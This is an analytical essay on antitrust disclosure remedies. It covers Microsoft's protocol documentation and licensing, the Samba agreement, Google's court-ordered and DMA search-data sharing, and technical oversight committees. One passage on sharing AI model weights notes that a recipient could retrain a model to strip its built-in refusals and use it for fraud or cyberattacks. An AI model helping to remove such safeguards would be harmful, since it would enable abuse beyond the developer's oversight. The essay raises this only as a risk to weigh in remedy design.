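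The Commission let Microsoft charge a reasonable price. The order was better drafted than III.E in one respect, because the words "complete and accurate" set a quality standard from the first day. Even so, the Commission decided in November 2005 that Microsoft's documentation was inadequate. An enforcer can cite a written standard, but somebody still has to test the documents against it.

### The offer of source code

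In January 2006 Microsoft offered to let licensees see Windows source code, in an attempt to end the dispute in Europe. In February it extended the offer to US licensees, at no extra cost and with training. Page and Childers think this should have been enough in the United States, because the source code contained the protocols.

The US plaintiffs welcomed the offer, and the committee changed its procedure. When its engineers found a gap in the documents, they would first look for the answer in the code. They would send Microsoft the questions they could not readily answer this way, and Microsoft would have 60 days to resolve any that blocked the committee's work. The committee applied the new deadline to 71 of its old issues.

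The U.S. Department of Justice reported in May 2006 that the committee had found only five of Microsoft's first 58 answers completely resolved the issue. These issues were probably harder than average, because the committee had already set aside any whose answers it could easily find in the code. But it also checked a sample of answers to less urgent issues, and slightly less than a third were satisfactory. Microsoft then assigned senior engineers to the work and added quality checks, and about two-thirds of its next 37 answers succeeded.

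Source code is a bad substitute for a specification because it shows everything a program does without distinguishing the behaviour that other programs depend on. A licensee first has to find the parts of Windows that deal with a given protocol, then decide which behaviour its own server must copy. If the code sends message A before message B, the PC may need them in that order, or a programmer may just have happened to write it that way. A good specification states in a sentence whether the order matters, which a licensee may be unable to work out from the code.

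Studying Microsoft's code also creates a legal risk. Licensees were supposed to write their own software, and a programmer who has studied Microsoft's code will find it harder to prove that a similar passage is not a copy. That risk alone might lead a small company not to read the code.

The offer had an even weaker basis in Europe, where Microsoft was offering code in place of the specifications that the Commission had ordered. In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft because the documentation was still inadequate.

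The code was useful to the committee, whose job was to check the documents, because its engineers could use it to settle some questions without waiting for Microsoft. But a court that accepts code in place of documentation moves the work of explaining the product from the company that built it to each of its competitors.

### Starting again

By the spring of 2006 the process had broken down. Microsoft put one of its most senior executives, Robert Muglia, in charge. He concluded that correcting one TDI at a time would not produce satisfactory documents in the foreseeable future, and that his staff should rewrite large parts from scratch.

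The U.S. Department of Justice describes a four-step plan. The parties would agree on a specification for the new documents and then on a schedule, Microsoft would rewrite the documentation protocol by protocol, and the committee would test the result. The US parties started from a specification that Microsoft had recently agreed on with the European Commission's monitoring trustee, the outside expert who advised the Commission on compliance. The committee had already reviewed two sample documents that followed this specification. They were much easier to understand and resolved most of the critical issues that the committee's engineers had found in the old versions.

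Microsoft changed the intended reader, telling the court that the new documents would serve people with limited knowledge of Windows. This made sense for an order meant to help outsiders. It also suggests that the old documents had generated so many questions because people who know a system well leave out what seems obvious to them.

The staff also changed from the original ten, who were all technical writers. By March 2006 about 83 employees were working on the project, and by May more than 210, including 150 engineers and program managers from the teams that built the products. The number reached about 630 in January 2008. The actual growth was somewhat smaller, because many people worked on the documents only part-time and the last figure includes the European project. The involvement of engineers may have mattered more than the total, because the people who had written the code were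 the best source of information about protocols that nobody had ever documented.

Judge Kollar-Kotelly of the US District Court for the District of Columbia later concluded that Microsoft could have produced documents of this kind at the outset if it had devoted enough resources to them, since the rewrite had not depended on any new technology. She was probably right about the resources. But it is less clear that anyone knew in 2002 what the documents should look like, because the parties went through three standards before they found one that worked.

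In late 2006 Microsoft also began to write *test suites*, programs that send Windows a series of messages and check whether it responds as the documentation describes. Unlike a parser, which can check an unusual message only when one occurs, a test suite can provoke one.

The committee had good reason to keep building prototypes, though Page and Childers thought the test suites made them redundant and found it curious that the committee continued. A test suite can show that a document describes Windows correctly, but it cannot test, as a prototype does, whether an outsider will understand the document, especially if Microsoft's own engineers wrote both the document and the suite.

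The rewrite went fairly well. In a June 2007 report to the court, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the plaintiffs said the project was on schedule. They were encouraged by the quality of the new documents but could draw no final conclusions without significant further testing. The finished documentation was more than 25,000 pages long, about five times the length of the original.

### The missing protocols

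All these tests started from Microsoft's own list of protocols, so an engineer could find errors in the documentation of a listed protocol but would not necessarily notice that a protocol was missing from the list.

In February 2007 Microsoft reported that an internal audit had found more protocols to document, about thirty according to Page and Childers. Ten were new and belonged to the next version of Windows for servers. Another ten were minor protocols that Microsoft had to describe for the rest to make sense. The last ten should have been on the list from the start, so the 2002 programme had omitted roughly one protocol in twelve. The plaintiffs said they were "particularly troubled" to learn this so late.

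They responded by having outside consulting firms check the audit. One firm reviewed Microsoft's method, and another wrote programs to search the Windows source code for protocols that Microsoft should have identified. Page and Childers report in their later article that this search found further "protocol elements."

The source code was the right thing to examine here because an auditor could use it to check whether the list was complete, even though rivals could not easily build a server from it. If the parties had made this check in 2002, they would have known from the start how much there was to document, and Microsoft might have seen sooner that ten writers were not enough.

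### How good is good enough?

By January 2008 Microsoft had delivered the rewritten documents, and more than 900 TDIs were open against them, about one for every 28 pages. Some of the plaintiff states wanted the judgments extended, so Kollar-Kotelly had to interpret this number.

Writing for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, she held that licensees still did not have "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable" documentation. She wrote that, in practice, Microsoft had never complied with III.E. She made no formal finding of non-compliance because nobody had asked for one and the parties had negotiated a solution to each dispute. She praised the committee's work and noted that the committee, not Microsoft, had found most of the problems.

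Page and Childers agree that the documents should be complete, accurate and usable, but they object to the word "certifiably." As they read it, Microsoft would comply only when the committee's engineers had no more complaints, and in a set of documents this large that might never happen. The committee worked for the plaintiffs, who wanted the option of a longer decree, and Microsoft paid all the costs, so neither the committee nor the plaintiffs had much reason to stop complaining.

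They propose to judge Microsoft as the market would judge a software company that wanted outsiders to build on its product. Such a company would find out what developers needed and write documentation to meet those needs. It would fix the worst errors first and release the documents on a fixed date, knowing that some errors remained. After that, it would be judged by whether it solved the problems that real developers reported.

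By this measure Microsoft was doing well. In June 2008 it listed 1,276 issues from licensees, of which only 12 were still open. Microsoft also told the court that it knew of no licensee unable to use a protocol because of flaws in the documentation, and the plaintiffs did not contradict this.

The European Commission had meanwhile adopted a similar test. In autumn 2007 it accepted that Microsoft was complying, because the information was now complete and accurate enough that "a software development project can be based on it." Microsoft still had to correct errors as licensees found them and keep the documents up to date.

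Page and Childers are right that a court needs a stopping rule. Kollar-Kotelly's formula set no numerical limit and did not separate serious errors from trivial ones, so the work could always grow. In 2008, for example, the plaintiffs wanted more documents explaining how the protocols work together in complex situations. Microsoft replied that this went beyond the judgments but agreed to write nineteen, and the plaintiffs warned that the list might change. The documents were probably useful, since most real tasks involve several protocols, but nobody could say how many would be enough.

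However, their evidence for the market test is weaker than it looks. The 12 open issues date from June 2008, after four years of testing by the committee and a complete rewrite. They show that licensees had few unresolved problems with the improved documents, not that the testing had been unnecessary. Microsoft also counted the issues itself. Its staff usually answered licensees' questions directly and recorded an issue only if they thought the question had revealed a fault in the documents. If they didn't record one, the next reader might have had to ask the same question.

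A more basic problem is that complaints come only from developers who are still trying to use the protocols. There were fewer than fifty licensees, and most had not released a product. A company that looked at the documents in 2003 and gave up would not appear in Microsoft's figures. Page and Childers believe that most software companies had no use for the protocols. They may be right, but a count of complaints can't show whether companies stayed away for that reason or because they had given up.

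Samba, their favourite tester, has a similar drawback. It is an open-source project that makes server software compatible with Windows, and it obtained the documentation after the European court ruled in 2007. Its programmers had spent years working out Microsoft's protocols by studying network traffic. They could certainly find errors that the committee's engineers would miss, but they could also fill a gap in the documentation from experience without noticing that it would stop the newcomers III.E was meant to make room for.

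The committee's tests are therefore the better guide until someone has built a product, after which developers' complaints are more useful. An order could use both by listing the tasks that likely licensees want to perform, having independent engineers implement each one from the documents, and classifying every issue by whether it stops the work. The company would pass once it had fixed all the issues that stopped the work, even if hundreds of smaller errors remained. It would then have to correct errors within a fixed time as developers reported them. Microsoft would still have failed this test in May 2006, when 57 of the issues that blocked the committee's work were past their 60-day deadline.

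## Choosing who receives the technology, and on what terms

Good documentation is useless to a company that can't get it, can't afford it or can't accept the conditions. A court that orders disclosure therefore also has to decide who may receive the material, what they pay and what they may do with it.

Publication is the simplest choice. When Microsoft put its Windows APIs on a website, developers didn't have to sign a contract, and nobody had to judge which of them deserved access. But a company can't take back what it has published, and it gives up most of its chance to charge for it. With a licence open to anyone, the company can collect a royalty and impose conditions, though each condition will deter some applicants. A court can also restrict the material to vetted recipients. Vetting is slow, but it makes sense if a careless or dishonest recipient could hurt people outside the case.

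A court can let the owner charge a royalty, which pays for the value of the technology, or only the marginal cost of preparing and sending a copy. It can also make the owner supply the material for free. Microsoft's protocol licence started with a royalty and later became free.

### Few takers for Microsoft's protocols

The US judgments let Microsoft license its protocols on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. As Page and Childers explain, Microsoft could charge royalties and forbid licensees to pass the licence on. At first it also asked for a non-disclosure agreement and a $50,000 deposit against future royalties.

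By July 2003, eleven months after the programme opened, four companies had signed. Judge Kollar-Kotelly said she was "very, very concerned." The government asked for nine changes to the licence and a new royalty structure. Microsoft bought full-page newspaper advertisements and contacted more than 100 companies a second time. The terms improved steadily over the next five years, but the number of licensees grew slowly.

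| Date | Licensees | Terms on offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2003 | 4 | The original licence |
| April 2004 | 14 | A simpler licence, with royalties that depended on the task |
| June 2007 | 29 with royalty-bearing licences, 12 with free licences for published and standard protocols | Windows source code, 500 hours of free support, royalties suspended |
| February 2008 | 47 | Rewritten documentation, newly free on Microsoft's website |

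Most licensees wanted the protocols for one narrow task, such as streaming media. By June 2007 only six had taken the general licence, which covered every protocol. Three of these were selling products, two had never opened the documentation, and one had gone out of business. All licensees together had released about fourteen products. The clause was meant to produce products that might grow into rivals to Windows, but Page and Childers could not find one among them.

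The Justice Department asked companies that had declined a licence why, and the plaintiffs reported the answers in January 2004. Some companies objected to the terms because they found the royalty too high or the restrictions too many, or because they wanted source code. Others did not need the protocols. A third group had not done the legal and technical work to find out whether the licence was worth having. The summary that Page and Childers quote does not include how many companies gave each answer.

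Microsoft then dealt with most of the complaints about terms. It suspended royalties in August 2006 and published the documentation free of charge in 2008. By June 2008 people had downloaded parts of it more than 146,000 times, according to Page and Childers. Downloads are weak evidence of how many products used the documentation, because one engineer can account for many of them. The number of licensees also became a poor measure of use once anyone could read the documents without a licence.

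Page and Childers conclude that most developers had no use for the protocols "in any form and at any price." Their best evidence is that Microsoft removed one obstacle after another and still signed up fewer than ten companies a year. Only two licensees came to the first event at which Microsoft's engineers offered to test and debug their products for free, and by June 2007 only one company had used a permanent laboratory set up for the same purpose. Developers could also connect to Windows by other means, as Novell did, and a company that hoped to displace Windows would be reluctant to build its product on a licence from Microsoft.

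The other explanation is that the terms were bad in 2003, when interest in this kind of server software was probably greatest. The licence was expensive and the documents were poor. Both had improved by 2008, but by then many popular programs ran on web servers and reached users through a browser, so they did not need Microsoft's private protocols. The royalty holiday was also less generous than it looked, because Microsoft at first promised it only until the plaintiffs judged the documentation substantially complete. A company planning to sell a product for ten years still had to budget for royalties.

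Most of the commercial companies that refused a licence probably did so because they didn't want the information, since otherwise better terms should have led to at least a small surge in licensees by 2007. But the US licence had also excluded a developer that badly wanted the information, which couldn't be seen from the number of licensees.

### The Samba licence

Samba, the project that makes servers compatible with Windows, is open source, so anyone may copy and change it. It began in 1991, when Andrew Tridgell, a doctoral student in Australia, wanted his PC to work with another company's server. IBM, Apple, Sun and Novell later built server products on it, according to *Bargaining in the Shadow of the European Microsoft Decision* (Page and Childers, 2008). Marti (2010), in *Samba with Active Directory*, found Samba in every inexpensive network storage device on sale. Samba could not yet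 fully imitate Active Directory, the Microsoft system that checks users' identities and permissions across an office network.

An ordinary protocol licence did not suit a free software project like Samba. Carlo Piana, a lawyer for the Free Software Foundation Europe, told CDRinfo that a royalty on each copy is impossible to pay if nobody knows how many copies exist. Samba publishes its source code, so its programmers could not promise to keep secret everything they learned. Its own licence, the GNU General Public License, requires anyone who passes on the program to pass on any patent rights needed to use it. The US programme also left out server-to-server protocols, which Samba needed for Active Directory.

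The European case produced better terms. In October 2007, a month after Microsoft lost in court, its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, reached an agreement with the European competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes. Developers could have everything except the patents for a single payment of €10,000. The patents would cost at most 0.4% of the revenue from a product that used them. Samba still objected to the patent royalty and the secrecy terms, so the Commission's monitoring trustee, Neil Barrett, brought the two sides together. Talks went faster once Samba's engineers could speak directly to Microsoft's.

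They signed on 20 December 2007. A new non-profit foundation paid the €10,000 and held the licence on behalf of open-source developers. The money came out of Samba's travel and expenses budget, according to *Samba Project to provide Windows protocol access to all open source developers*. The main terms were these:

- Developers keep Microsoft's documents confidential, but they may publish the code they write from them, including comments that explain how it works.
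- Three months after a developer stops using the documents, the duty of secrecy no longer covers what that person remembers.
- Microsoft lists the patents that it claims cover the protocols and promises not to sue over any others. Samba gets no patent licence and has to program around the listed ones.
- If Microsoft gives anyone else better terms in a similar agreement, Samba can have them too, as the Samba Team's *PFIF agreement* explains.

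The patent list may have helped Samba more than a discount. A small project can design around a patent it knows about, but the threat of an unknown one could deter every company that sells Samba in a product.

Samba 4.0 came out on 11 December 2012. The Samba Team (2012) called it the first free-software server compatible with Active Directory, and credited Microsoft's documentation and testing by Microsoft's engineers. Microsoft said it was pleased, although The Register (2012) pointed out that its help had not been entirely voluntary.

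The release also helped settle an old argument over whether rivals needed more than Microsoft's protocols. Microsoft had told the European court that servers sharing the work of Active Directory must have identical internal logic, so rivals would also need its private algorithms. Tridgell answered that the protocols these servers used were no different in kind from the others and that Microsoft was keeping them secret. In 2012 the Samba Team reported that its servers could join a Microsoft network and that Microsoft's servers could join a Samba network. Samba used Microsoft's descriptions of how Windows behaves as well as the message formats, but it never needed the Windows source code.

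The disclosure probably saved Samba years of work and made the result more reliable, but the project might have succeeded without the order. It already had a working prototype in 2007, and its programmers had worked without Microsoft's help for sixteen years. Jeremy Allison, one of the project's leaders, expected the documents to let Samba finish sooner, and did not say that it would fail without them. The Samba Team's thanks are a fairly good sign that the disclosure helped, since the team had given evidence against Microsoft and did not usually praise it.

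So the disclosure was of some use, but it did not achieve the original aim of the US judgments, which was to bring new competition to Windows on PCs. Samba competes with Windows on servers. Page and Childers expected the Samba licence to matter more than any granted in the United States. Their figures could also miss some of its effect, because every company that built on Samba could benefit from that one licence without appearing in Microsoft's count. Allison was looking forward to the documents partly because the US technical committee had forced Microsoft to rewrite them.

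Page and Childers worried that Samba would get enough to clone Microsoft's server software and give it away. A Microsoft lawyer, David Heiner, told them, "Everything we sell, they want to distribute for free." Microsoft still sells Windows Server, but the worry was reasonable, and it becomes more so as a disclosure comes closer to handing over the product itself.

### What Google must share, and with whom

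Judge Mehta restricted who could receive Google's search data because it contains what people typed. Windows protocols don't raise this concern, since they reveal nothing about the people who use Windows.

His September 2025 opinion requires Google to share two kinds of data. The first is a one-time list of the web pages in its index. The list gives each page's address, marks duplicates, and records when Google first saw and last visited the page, whether it looks like spam and which type of device it suits. The second is the user data behind two of Google's ranking systems, Glue and RankEmbed, including queries and how people responded to the results. Mehta did not require Google to share its scores for the quality and popularity of pages, or its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things.

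A rival will need time to turn this data into a good search engine. Meanwhile, Google must offer it syndication, which means answering the rival's queries, for a fee, with Google results and search advertisements that the rival can show its users. Mehta limited the amount of syndication so that no rival could rely on it permanently.

Critics thought Mehta had cut too much. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, said after the ruling that the remedies would not force the necessary changes. The index list does contain little information. A rival learns that a page about knee pain exists and is not spam, but not how highly Google rates it. The rival has to fetch and assess the page itself. Mehta argued that the order should help rivals compete without giving them Google's own work. The government did not appeal against this part of the order.

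Only a qualified competitor may receive the data or the syndicated results. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) lists four conditions. The company must:

- meet data security standards that the plaintiffs approve;
- agree to regular security and privacy audits;
- show a plan to invest and compete in or with the market for search engines or search advertisements;
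- pose no risk to US national security.

The words "in or with" matter to AI companies, because a chatbot can compete with search engines without being one.

Google also wanted every recipient to qualify again each year. It warned that a company might get certified, drop its plans to compete and resell Google's results under its own name. The plaintiffs called the yearly requirement red tape and preferred to audit companies that aroused suspicion. In December 2025, Mehta sided with Google in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, reasoning that an audit usually comes after the damage is done.

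Google's other objection was privacy. Removing names from searches is not enough to protect users' identities. In 2006, AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with a number in place of each name, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Under the US judgment, the plaintiffs choose the privacy safeguards after consulting the technical committee, and Google then has six months to put them in place.

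In early May 2026 there was still no application procedure, so no AI company could have qualified. Several companies had asked how to apply, but the Justice Department did not name them. The department expected access to begin in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. Google has complained that the enforcers' proposals go beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

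### The European version

In Europe, a statute requires Google to share search data, so nobody first had to prove that it had broken the law. The Digital Markets Act puts special duties on the largest online platforms, including a duty to offer rival search engines anonymised data on fair terms. The European Commission specified what Google must do in a decision of 16 July 2026. AI chatbots with a search function qualify, and Gulf Times' *Google required to open up to AI, search engine rivals* (2026) names OpenAI among the companies that Google will have to help.

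The Commission acted because Google's own offer had attracted no meaningful interest. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), Google had excluded chatbots and removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries from the data. A search engine already gets enough common queries to handle them well. Unusual queries improve it most, but they are also the most likely to reveal who typed them. A company can therefore formally comply with a sharing order while using a privacy filter so strict that the remaining data is almost useless.

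The Commission's method has three main steps. First, Google removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily link two searches by the same person. Such links revealed the identity of the woman in Georgia. Google then deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses. Finally, it makes the remaining details vaguer, and deletes more queries if necessary, until every user shares a location, device type and language with at least 999 others.

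The second step has a good chance of keeping a rare query if every word in it is common, as in "can I paint a wet fence in winter". It is harder to predict how much of the data will remain in practice. Google had until November 2026 to finish the dataset.

Contracts address the remaining risk. A recipient must keep the data in a separate environment and may not combine it with other data, pass it on or try to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks the recipient before it gets any data, again within six months and then every year.

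The rules on use matter most to AI companies. A chatbot developer may use the data to improve the search engine that finds web pages for the chatbot, but not to train a general-purpose AI model or to copy Google's results systematically. These limits will be difficult to police because a trained model doesn't contain a list of its training data. The auditor will have to inspect the developer's training records and the systems that hold the data. In the United States, a template licence will set the limits on use.

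Europe also relies more on fixed thresholds. A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the European Union, and either two years of business there or more than €50 million of investment. These tests are quicker to apply than the American test of whether a company has a convincing plan to compete. But a newcomer has to attract 50,000 users before it can get the data that would help it attract them.

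Google may charge what the sharing costs it, plus a reasonable return on any capital it must invest to do so. It can sometimes add a margin, for instance if the recipient is itself a very large company, but never for small and medium-sized companies. Each recipient can receive the data for up to five years, always with a delay of at least a week. The Commission thinks these limits will encourage recipients to develop their own technology. Companies can try samples before they buy, which would have helped the developers who had to decide about Microsoft's protocols without knowing what was in them. Google has until January 2027 to settle its prices.

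### If the asset is an AI model

Most of these arrangements depend on the recipient continuing to need something from the defendant. Search data goes stale, so a company that breaks the rules loses the next delivery and soon has little of value. But a model's weights keep working without further deliveries, so if a court withdraws a recipient's certificate a year later, the recipient may still have a usable copy, and so may anyone it gave one to.

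Disclosing a model's weights could also do more harm than disclosing a protocol. A rival that misuses a protocol mostly costs Microsoft money. Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it to drop the refusals its developer built in, then use it for fraud or cyberattacks out of the developer's sight. Publication would make sense only for a model whose weights are already public. A licence open to anyone on reasonable terms would be nearly as risky, because a single leak could make the weights public. Certification would have to test whether a company can protect the weights from skilled thieves, since an honest plan to compete is no evidence that it can.

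Pricing would also need to change for AI models. Google collects search data in the course of its business, so it still has a reason to collect more if the price covers only the cost of sharing. Training a model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing, so a recipient who paid only the cost of sharing would get the benefit of the whole investment nearly free.

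Syndication is a better precedent for helping rivals. Google answers their queries but keeps its index and ranking systems, and an AI developer could likewise run its model for competitors and keep the weights. The developer could then watch for misuse and cut off offenders. Competitors might still use the answers to train their own models, so the order would need something like Europe's ban on systematic copying. If the purpose is to check a claim about the model, the court needs to disclose the model only to a few trusted experts, who can examine it without taking a copy.

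## Appointing technical overseers

Judges usually can't tell whether a company's source code matches its documentation, or whether a privacy filter removes more data than it needs to, so courts appoint experts to check. A US judge may appoint a special master, who handles part of a case and reports back. The Microsoft and Google judgments use technical committees, and the European Commission has used monitoring trustees. An order appointing any of these overseers has to specify who picks them, who pays them, what they may inspect and what a court may do with their findings.

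### What a court can delegate

In October 1997, before its main antitrust case, the Justice Department accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier consent decree by making PC manufacturers take Internet Explorer along with Windows 95. That December, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, as special master and asked him to propose findings of fact and conclusions of law. Neither side had asked for a master, and Microsoft objected. The D.C. Circuit suspended Lessig's work in February 1998 and cancelled the appointment in June.

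The appeals court objected that Lessig had been given the whole dispute to resolve, both what the decree meant and whether Microsoft had violated it. In 1957 the Supreme Court had held that neither a crowded calendar nor a complicated case justifies sending an antitrust trial to a master. Judges may still use masters for narrower work, such as checking how a company carries out a decree. Microsoft had also accused Lessig of bias over an email he had sent to someone at Netscape, but the court did not base its decision on that.

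The European Commission faced a similar limit. Its 2004 decision required Microsoft to propose and pay for a monitoring trustee who could demand documents, question employees, enter premises and read Windows source code, all without going through the Commission. In September 2007, the Court of First Instance upheld most of the decision but struck down these terms. The court reasoned that the Commission could not hand its investigative powers to a private person who would act on his own initiative, and that no law allowed it to make Microsoft pay for the trustee.

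The Commission could still hire an outside expert and itself put the expert's questions to Microsoft. Neil Barrett, the trustee, stayed on as an adviser and helped with the Samba licence. In 2009 the Commission replaced the full-time trustee with consultants it hired as needed.

A company can agree to more supervision than an authority could impose. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google made binding commitments to the French competition authority in a dispute over copyright in news articles. The authority later fined Google €250 million for breaking those commitments, partly because the company had not cooperated with the monitoring trustee.

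### The Microsoft committee

The states that refused to settle with Microsoft in 2002 asked for a special master, but Judge Kollar-Kotelly declined to appoint one. The federal consent decree instead created a committee of three software experts, who could investigate and advise but could not issue rulings. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid all of the committee's costs.

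According to Arnao and colleagues, the committee had offices in Bellevue, near Microsoft's headquarters, and in Palo Alto, California. Its staff regularly read source code and interviewed employees. They also travelled to data centres to install software that monitored network traffic, and built tools to test Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before Microsoft released them. Testing before release let the committee raise problems while they were still fairly easy to fix.

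By 2006 the committee had grown from its three original members to a group of 40, run day to day by a general manager. Its job had also grown to include setting deadlines for Microsoft's replies to documentation issues, investigating complaints from other companies, and writing some of the documentation, which Microsoft sometimes adopted unchanged. The committee met regularly with the judge, Kollar-Kotelly, but it was not a neutral adviser to her. In 2002 she had described it as the "enforcement arm of the government," which Judge Mehta later quoted in the Google case.

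Writing for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, Arnao and colleagues consider the committee a success. They attribute this to its expert staff, its deep access to Microsoft and its habit of settling disputes early. They draw heavily on *Antitrust Enforcement and Big Tech*, a 2021 article by Jay Himes, Jason Nieh and Ron Schnell, and also on Renata Hesse's *Section 2 Remedies and U.S. v. Microsoft* (2009). Himes, Nieh and Schnell argue that the judgments had to use general terms because the court knew far less than Microsoft about how Windows worked. The committee turned those terms into measurable tasks.

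These writers know the subject well, but most had a stake in it. Schnell was the committee's general manager, and Himes ran antitrust enforcement for New York, one of the plaintiff states. Hesse had headed the Justice Department's Networks and Technology Enforcement Section, according to the transcript of a 2007 FTC hearing. The contributors to the Knight-Georgetown report include an employee of DuckDuckGo, which wants Google's data and would benefit from a strong committee.

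Page and Childers take the opposite view. They call the protocol clause by far the hardest and most costly part of the judgments to enforce. They blame some of the cost on the growing demands of the committee, which had little reason to stop testing while Microsoft was paying for it.

Each account fits part of the history. In 2006 the committee was right to keep pushing, because most of Microsoft's first answers to its hardest questions were inadequate. A committee of 40 was also small compared with the staff Microsoft had working on the documents. The complaint about growing demands is stronger from 2008 on, when licensees had few unresolved problems but the plaintiffs were still asking for new kinds of document. By then it was more important to limit the committee's task than to cut its staff.

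### Google's committee

Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia borrowed much of the Microsoft design, but his final judgment changed several terms, mostly in ways that strengthen the committee.

| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google search, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Three experts in software design and programming | Five experts in some mix of software, information retrieval, AI, economics, behavioural science, privacy and security |
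| Who chooses them | The plaintiffs choose one, Microsoft one, and those two the third | The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google choose one each; a majority of those three chooses the other two |
| Ban on earlier work for the company or its competitors | One year before appointment | Six months before appointment |
| Ban on later work for them | Two years | One year |
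| Who pays | Microsoft | Google |
| Access | Source code, systems, premises, documents and employees | The same, with algorithms named as well |
| Findings as evidence | Never | Allowed when the plaintiffs enforce the judgment |
| Testimony by members | Forbidden | Nobody can compel it |

Google nominates one member but has limited influence over the choice of the others. The plaintiffs nominate two, who can outvote Google's nominee when the three choose the remaining members. Microsoft's nominee, by contrast, had to agree to the third member. The federal government's nominee chairs Google's committee. Google can object to a candidate only for lacking the required expertise or having a conflict of interest.

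The committee also answers to the plaintiffs, who approve its staff and expenses. It reports to them every three months for the first three years and every six months after that, and it must tell them immediately if it suspects a violation. It can also investigate complaints from other companies without revealing who made them.

The new rule on evidence matters most if the plaintiffs accuse Google of disobeying the judgment. In the Microsoft case, the committee's findings could not appear in court, so even if it had spent months establishing that a protocol description was wrong, the plaintiffs would have had to prove it again with other witnesses. But that restriction also let Microsoft's engineers talk to the committee fairly freely, and Google's engineers have more reason to be careful.

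The rule is also somewhat unfair to Google, because its lawyers can't cross-examine committee members about the report. They can challenge the report with their own evidence, but that may not reveal how the committee reached its conclusion. If an important dispute depended on a report, Mehta could use Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to appoint a separate expert whom both sides could question.

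Another Google case shows what a more neutral committee might look like. In 2023 a jury found that Google had unlawfully monopolised the distribution of Android apps, in a suit by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. Judge James Donato's injunction of October 2024 provided for a three-member technical committee. Epic and Google would each choose one member, and those two would choose the third. Each side would pay its own nominee and half the cost of the third member. The committee would try to settle technical disputes, and either side could go to the judge if the committee failed.

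The federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld that injunction in July 2025. In his December opinion for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Mehta quoted the ruling to support his own committee. The appeals court had praised a process for resolving "inevitable disputes between the parties." That description fits Donato's committee better than Mehta's, because a committee that works for one side can investigate vigorously but is badly placed to settle that side's disputes.

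In September 2025, before Mehta adopted the design, Google filed a brief asking him to reject the plaintiffs' proposals for the committee and for compliance (Google, 2025). It also objected that another proposal gave the plaintiffs "unilateral decision-making control" over privacy and security safeguards. Google wanted to limit the committee to technical questions, but Mehta replied that Microsoft's committee had many of the same broad functions.

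Mehta gave Google the right to object in court to any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires. This avoids the problem in the Lessig appointment, because the judge keeps the final word, but it could leave him settling every small disagreement. He wrote that he was wary of becoming a referee for "the minutiae" of the judgment. Both sides promised to bring him only the most important conflicts, but he said he was sceptical.

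### Pay, scope and a slow start

A monitor's fees and the scope of his work can quickly become the main dispute, as they did in the Apple e-books case. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to review the company's antitrust compliance policies and training. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour, and his first bill, for about two weeks, was roughly $138,000. He also asked to interview Apple's most senior executives and its directors. Apple accused him of conducting a roving investigation and asked the courts to stop him.

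In February 2014 the federal appeals court in New York let Bromwich continue, but specified that he could assess only whether Apple had a suitable compliance programme and was teaching it to the right people, not whether those people were obeying the law. In 2015 the same court refused to remove him, although it criticised him for giving the plaintiffs a sworn statement to use against Apple's motion. The Justice Department let the appointment end that October, after two years, but complained that Apple had never really cooperated.

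Bromwich reviewed policies and training, not software, but a technical overseer raises the same questions about price and scope. The Google judgment defines the committee's scope in detail and leaves much of the price to negotiation. It requires fees to be "reasonable." To challenge a bill as too high, Google must object within ten days, prove its case in court and put the disputed money in escrow. It normally pays the committee's legal costs as well as its own, even if it wins. These rules make it hard for Google to underfund the committee, but they also strengthen the incentive that worried Page and Childers, because challenging a bill could leave Google paying both sides' legal fees.

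Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026. Before they started work, the two sides disagreed about their hours, pay and length of service. PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026) reports that the government and the states wanted full-time members paid like senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-time members on terms closer to those of the case's expert witnesses. Google also proposed one-year terms because it expected most of the work to come in the first year, although the judgment had already set an initial term of three years for these members.

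By 30 March, the members had signed their service and confidentiality agreements, as well as an indemnity agreement that protects them if someone sues them over their work. Google did not return its own signature pages until 27 April. The US Department of Justice told the court in May that the committee had formed a legal entity and hired people to run its accounts and recruitment. The committee had sent Google its first invoices on 8 April and received payment on 28 April.

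Access to the code took longer. The judgment entitles the committee to study Google's source code and algorithms, but only under a separate confidentiality agreement. Google sent its first draft on 14 April, and the agreement was still unsigned when the plaintiffs filed their report three weeks later. In early April the committee had also asked to interview a Google employee who knew about data security, so that it could write its own security plan. According to the plaintiffs, Google had still not named anyone a month later, though it said it had identified the right person.

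That account comes from Google's opponents. Some delay was inevitable because lawyers had to write each agreement from scratch. The delays still protected Google's position, since rivals could not receive data until the committee had helped write the licences and entry rules. A future judge could attach the confidentiality, indemnity and source-code agreements to the judgment, so that committee members could start work soon after their appointment.

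The judgment called for all five members within 60 days, by early February. The last two joined in May, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. The five are:

- Tammy Savage, the chair, a former Microsoft executive nominated by the Justice Department;
- Gerry Campbell, a former AOL executive nominated by the Colorado group;
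- John Abowd, a Cornell economics professor nominated by Google;
- Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor of economics and computer science who studies auctions and markets for data;
- CJ Saretto, chief technology officer of the legal services company Axiom, who worked at Microsoft from 2001 to 2015.

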